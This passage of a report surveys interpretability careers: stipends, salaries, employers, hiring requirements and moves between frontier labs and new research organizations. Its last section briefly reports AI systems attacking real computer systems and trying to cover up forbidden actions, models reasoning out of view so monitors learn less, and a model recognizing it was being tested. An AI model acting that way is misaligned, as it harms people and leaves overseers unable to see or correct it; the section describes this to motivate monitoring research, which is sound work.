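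In the same survey, 30 percent of the 72 alumni who responded, or about 22 people, would have joined MATS without any stipend. MATS also noted that alumni had often been willing to accept less than they received. The survey provides very little information about the jobs they took later, so these answers don't establish that they care little about money.

Three months without the 2023 stipend would have cost a fellow $14,400, while choosing Timaeus's minimum salary over OpenAI's early-career salary would cost $215,000 every year, about fifteen times as much. Someone may also be happy to work unpaid for three months partly because it could lead to a well-paid job, and free housing makes this easier. The alumni were also answering a hypothetical question about a program they had already completed, and most of them had liked it.

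MATS alumni may also care less about pay than other people with the same skills. MATS intended its low stipend to put off career-minded applicants, and if it did, the survey's respondents had been selected for their willingness to accept less.

Some researchers left frontier labs for new organizations, but it's unclear how much money they gave up. Daniel Johnson may have given up shares but not much salary when he left Google DeepMind for Transluce, if Transluce's salaries in 2024 were close to its current ones. Tom McGrath also left Google DeepMind, but as a cofounder of Goodfire he presumably owns far more than 0.10 percent of it. If Goodfire does well, he could earn more than he would have by staying.

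A better example is Bloom's senior colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute who, by his account, turned away from jobs at frontier labs. A government institute can't offer equity, so they are probably giving up a good deal of money, though Bloom did not say what anyone earned.

Moves to the labs are just as hard to interpret. Neither Stefan Heimersheim nor Bilal Chughtai is known to have mentioned pay as a reason for joining Google DeepMind, and a lab offers large models and computing power as well as money. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun may have earned more at Goodfire than at Apollo, but they also had research to continue.

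Employers act as if pay matters. Kidd said that funders such as Coefficient Giving understand that "you have to pay to play", and that nonprofits like METR are trying hard to compete for people. Apollo and Timaeus raised their offers, which they probably wouldn't have done if they could already hire everyone they wanted. Anthropic offers to match some of the equity its employees donate, which gives people a financial reason to work there even if they intend to give most of the money away.

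A higher salary may not be enough to attract established academics. Few would want to give up a permanent post, as Daniel Murfet did, for a job that depends on the next grant. In April 2026, Timaeus announced a fellowship that lets tenured professors and other senior researchers contribute while keeping their existing positions.

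## How jobs and careers in interpretability changed

In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn (2022) saw a slight paradox in working without an employer. People who can plan and carry out their own research are usually people an existing organization wants to hire, and people who can't will probably do poor research alone. He still thought independent work made sense in many cases, for example when there were more good applicants than jobs, which he hoped was temporary. The five possible employers he named outside universities were three frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind), Redwood Research and Conjecture. About six months later, he was running Apollo.

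### Three working lives

| | Independent researcher, 2022 | Researcher at Timaeus or Simplex | Researcher at Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | None, unless the researcher arranged it | Founders and senior researchers | A small team, assigned during hiring |
| Choice of topic | Free, if a funder agreed | Within the organization's theory | Within the company's research areas |
| Models and computing | Mostly small open models, computing paid from the grant | Mostly small models, some with billions of parameters | Very large open models, and partners' models |
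| Publication | Free, but nobody required it | Papers and progress reports | Part of the job, alongside tools and customer projects |
| Job security | A grant, often for six months or a year | Depends on one or a few funders | Depends on investors and customers |
| Place of work | Anywhere | Remote work possible at Timaeus; Simplex has teams near Berkeley and in London | In the office five days a week, with one remote week a month |

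The entry on supervision at Timaeus and Simplex is partly an inference from how small both groups were.

Independent researchers probably lacked feedback more than anything else. *My first year in AI alignment* is a former software engineer's account of working in 2022 without a mentor or research partner. The engineer had to decide every morning what to do, and rarely had a clear reason to prefer one task over another. After most of a year on the concept of optimization, the engineer still didn't know whether it had been worth the time. People who heard about the work asked a few questions, but nobody wanted to use it in their own research. The engineer was working on mathematical theory, whereas interpretability researchers can at least run an experiment to see whether a method works, so they probably faced less uncertainty.

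The same engineer liked the freedom and found the idea of being given a research problem "bizarre". John Wentworth's guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* also presents having to set your own agenda as a big advantage for the right person. The new organizations offer less of this freedom. Simplex had its theory before it hired anyone. Goodfire considers applicants' interests but assigns each of them to a "pod" during the interview process. Depending on the pod, they might study how models represent information, try risky new techniques, or turn research into tools. Researchers who arrive with an established program seem to get more say in what they work on. Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun, for example, brought parameter decomposition with them from Apollo.

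Hobbhahn also said that independent researchers typically ran into obstacles, narrowed their question several times, and published something unfinished when the grant was about to run out. He advised people to commit to a public write-up from the start, even if it only reported that nothing had worked. Independent researchers don't get a degree, so they have to produce their own evidence of what they can do. At Goodfire, a research scientist's core responsibilities include publications, demonstrations and open-source code, but its customers presumably want to keep some results private, which was rarely a problem for someone on a grant.

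Access to models has improved the most. The largest model in the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper had 410 million parameters, and Goodfire has since recorded the activity of one with a trillion. But the most capable models belong to frontier labs, and outsiders can study their internals only on the labs' terms. For example, Transluce can now examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about that model.

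Goodfire also has the most money, though this does more to keep the company running than to sustain any particular kind of research. Apollo and Leap both continued after their original interpretability work ended. Independent researchers, by contrast, could lose their income while still working on the same question.

### New kinds of jobs

Goodfire places some of its scientists with customers in the life sciences. These scientists help a customer decide what to try to learn from a model trained on data such as DNA or medical images. They also find data, build missing tools and are responsible for finishing the project. Goodfire requires a strong background in machine learning and a doctorate, a medical degree or equivalent experience in biology. Familiarity with interpretability helps but isn't required. A computational biologist new to interpretability therefore probably has a better chance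 of being hired than a MATS fellow who has never worked with biological data.

Engineers who build interpretability tools can also find jobs more easily now. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia with a grant, and volunteers and researchers maintained much of the other early software. Transluce now advertises for research engineers, and Goodfire expects its scientists to work with engineers who turn prototypes into finished products.

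The most senior of the new jobs differs considerably from the interpretability work of 2022. In its July advertisement *Research Lead, Training* (2026), Goodfire seeks someone to run model training as it "develops and deploys its own models." The person would manage a team from the first day, hire more people, and decide with the chief scientist how to divide effort between research and finished models. Goodfire requires experience leading model training or closely related work "in a frontier AI environment", which few people can get outside a frontier lab. The minimum salary equals the maximum in Goodfire's older advertisement for research scientists.

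The training lead role is partly a management job, like the engineering post at Transluce. Independent researchers had nobody to manage, so the new organizations have created careers for people who are better at running a team than at doing experiments.

### What employers ask for

Goodfire wants at least two years of relevant experience. This applies even to Goodfire's *General Interest* advertisement, an open application for people who match none of its current vacancies. A fellow who spends three months at MATS and takes the longest extension has

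3 + 12 = 15 months

of research experience, nine months too little for someone who came straight from a first degree. Years spent on a doctorate may count, which would help people with backgrounds like Michael Pearce's. For research scientists, Goodfire also asks for a doctorate in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science, or equivalent experience. The word "equivalent" leaves some room for people with good public work but no doctorate, although Goodfire doesn't explain how it judges this.

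Familiarity with interpretability is only a preference for research scientists too. In writing, Sharkey asks for more interpretability experience from a MATS fellow than Goodfire does from an employee. The people Goodfire hires may well have plenty of it, since they compete for a small number of places. Still, the advertisement is aimed at experienced scientists in general and doesn't mention training programs.

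The office requirement excludes a different group, people who don't want to move near an office. According to Goodfire's *Careers* page, every job is full-time and in person five days a week in San Francisco. Later advertisements add New York and London, and the American ones allow one remote week a month. Hobbhahn had written that independent research made sense for several kinds of people, including those who wanted more time with their families, had other commitments, or wanted to live in a particular place. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, commented on the post that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move and few if any organizations that might have hired him accepted remote workers.

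A job at Goodfire would not have solved that problem for him, but one at Timaeus might have, since Timaeus hires remotely. At least one person, Aryaman Arora, works part-time at one of these organizations, Transluce.

### From fellow to mentor

Outside the labs, an interpretability researcher can now start as a fellow, become a staff researcher, lead a team and then mentor new fellows. Goodfire offers most of these steps within one company. Its three-month fellowship pairs each fellow with a senior researcher, and every fellow must produce something tangible by the end, such as a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure.

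Goodfire's description of the fellowship lists Pearce, co-founder Dan Balsam and Nick Wang beside its research on scientific discovery. Pearce was himself a MATS fellow in the summer of 2024, so he appears to have gone from fellow to staff researcher to possible mentor in less than two years. The description doesn't show whether he has supervised anyone, and he isn't known to lead a team.

No one is known to have gone from fellow to staff member to leader to mentor in that order. Paul Riechers and Joseph Bloom both went from fellow to leader to mentor, but they skipped the staff job by founding organizations. Bloom mentored at LASR Labs before becoming a team leader at the UK AI Security Institute, so he took the last two steps in a different setting and partly in reverse. Lucius Bushnaq has led research and mentors fellows, but he started on grants and isn't known to have been a fellow.

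The organizations may be too young for people from training programs to have risen to lead teams. Someone who joined Goodfire after the summer 2024 MATS cohort has had little more than two years to earn a promotion, and small organizations have few teams to lead. Goodfire and Resolution are the most likely places for such promotions to appear, though Resolution currently wants people who need little mentoring.

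### Moves between labs and new organizations

Researchers have moved in both directions between large AI companies and newer organizations. Tom McGrath left Google DeepMind for Goodfire, and Daniel Johnson left it for Transluce. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire and Neil Chowdhury of Transluce had both worked at OpenAI. Bilal Chughtai and Stefan Heimersheim went from Apollo to Google DeepMind, though Heimersheim worked at FAR.AI in between.

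Most people known to have left a new organization went somewhere other than a lab:

| Destination | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun |
| Resolution | Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Daniel Murfet, Marco Cozzi |
| UK AI Security Institute | Joseph Bloom |
| Google DeepMind | Bilal Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim |

Only two of these ten people ended up at a frontier lab, which is some evidence that the new organizations are an alternative to the labs rather than mainly a place to wait for a job at one. McGrath and Johnson's moves also support this, since both already worked at a lab and chose to leave. But the count includes only people whose next job is public, and seven of the ten moved in two groups. If a few less prominent researchers joined Anthropic or OpenAI without announcing it, the evidence would be weaker.

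The case that Apollo was a step towards a job at a lab rests mainly on Chughtai and Heimersheim. Both were still at Apollo in January 2025, and Apollo chose to focus on evals that year, so they may have needed new jobs even if they had never wanted to work at a lab. Their experience at Apollo probably helped them get those jobs, but that doesn't show they had planned to use Apollo that way.

Newcomers don't necessarily need one, because labs have their own entry routes. In October 2026, Anthropic published an interpretability project that Kola Ayonrinde led in its fellows program. Independent research could also lead to a job at a lab. In 2022, Hobbhahn said Neel Nanda was on the way to becoming a long-term independent researcher, and Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind.

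Some senior jobs require earlier experience at a frontier lab. Running training at Goodfire, for example, practically requires having done similar work at one. Goodfire may therefore be a later stage in the careers of lab researchers, whereas Apollo turned out to be an earlier stage for Chughtai and Heimersheim.

The two kinds of employer have also become less separate. Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, OpenAI considered buying it, and both Apollo and Transluce have agreed to send staff to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends. The visiting staff and OpenAI will get to know each other, which could lead to jobs there, though the program's cooling-off rules presumably limit how soon anyone can switch.

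So far, the evidence suggests that the new interpretability organizations are more an alternative to jobs elsewhere than a place to wait for one, at least for experienced researchers with a research agenda they want to pursue. Too few junior staff have public career histories to tell whether this is also true for them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction, without always starting from the smallest parts.

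One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from what a model writes. They often check for problems by reading its answers and written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that directly read a model's internal activity therefore become more urgent.

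AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, such as by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to do it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have spent a good deal of time on these investigations. They also want to predict how a planned training run will affect a model's behavior.

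Ayonrinde's project, which Lindsey coauthored, is an example of research that could serve these purposes. It improves the Jacobian lens, a way to read which concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how small changes in one quantity affect another. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in a text and uses the average to translate a layer's activity into words, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. The new version sorts the activity into groups, calculates a table for each group, and combines the tables, giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

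For instance, if someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" even though the model writes only "Austin". A monitor could use this reading without an explanation of how the network computed it, but someone trained in reverse engineering would want to find that explanation.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the decision, Nanda cited as an influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. So two of the best-known interpretability teams at frontier labs now put practical safety problems ahead of complete explanations.

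This probably means fewer lab jobs in long-term reverse engineering for people who trained in it. MATS fellows who work on parameter decomposition with Sharkey and Bushnaq may be the most at risk, because the method still works only on small models. Fellows who work with Nanda or Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind are more likely to learn what the labs now want. These are inferences, since Lindsey's announcement is only days old and any effect on hiring isn't visible yet.

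There are also signs that the skills will keep their value. Anthropic raised its advertised pay for interpretability researchers between January and May 2026, after the change had begun, so it does not seem to want fewer of them. In June, it published a fellows' project on sparse autoencoders, a method many researchers learned for the older kind of work. Lindsey's team also still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

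Heimersheim's move to Google DeepMind is the most direct evidence. He had helped invent parameter decomposition, and Google DeepMind still hired him after its team announced its change. He was at FAR.AI until February 2026, two months after that announcement. But he had also worked on detecting deception, which fits the new priorities well, and a specialist without such practical work might have found it harder to get hired.

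The labs' change could make the new organizations more important to people who still want to explain whole networks. Goodfire funds parameter decomposition, and Simplex and the Timaeus researchers at Resolution continue to develop their theories. A researcher might join Goodfire because the labs no longer offer the same work. But Goodfire has customers and investors, and it too may come to prefer research with quicker results.
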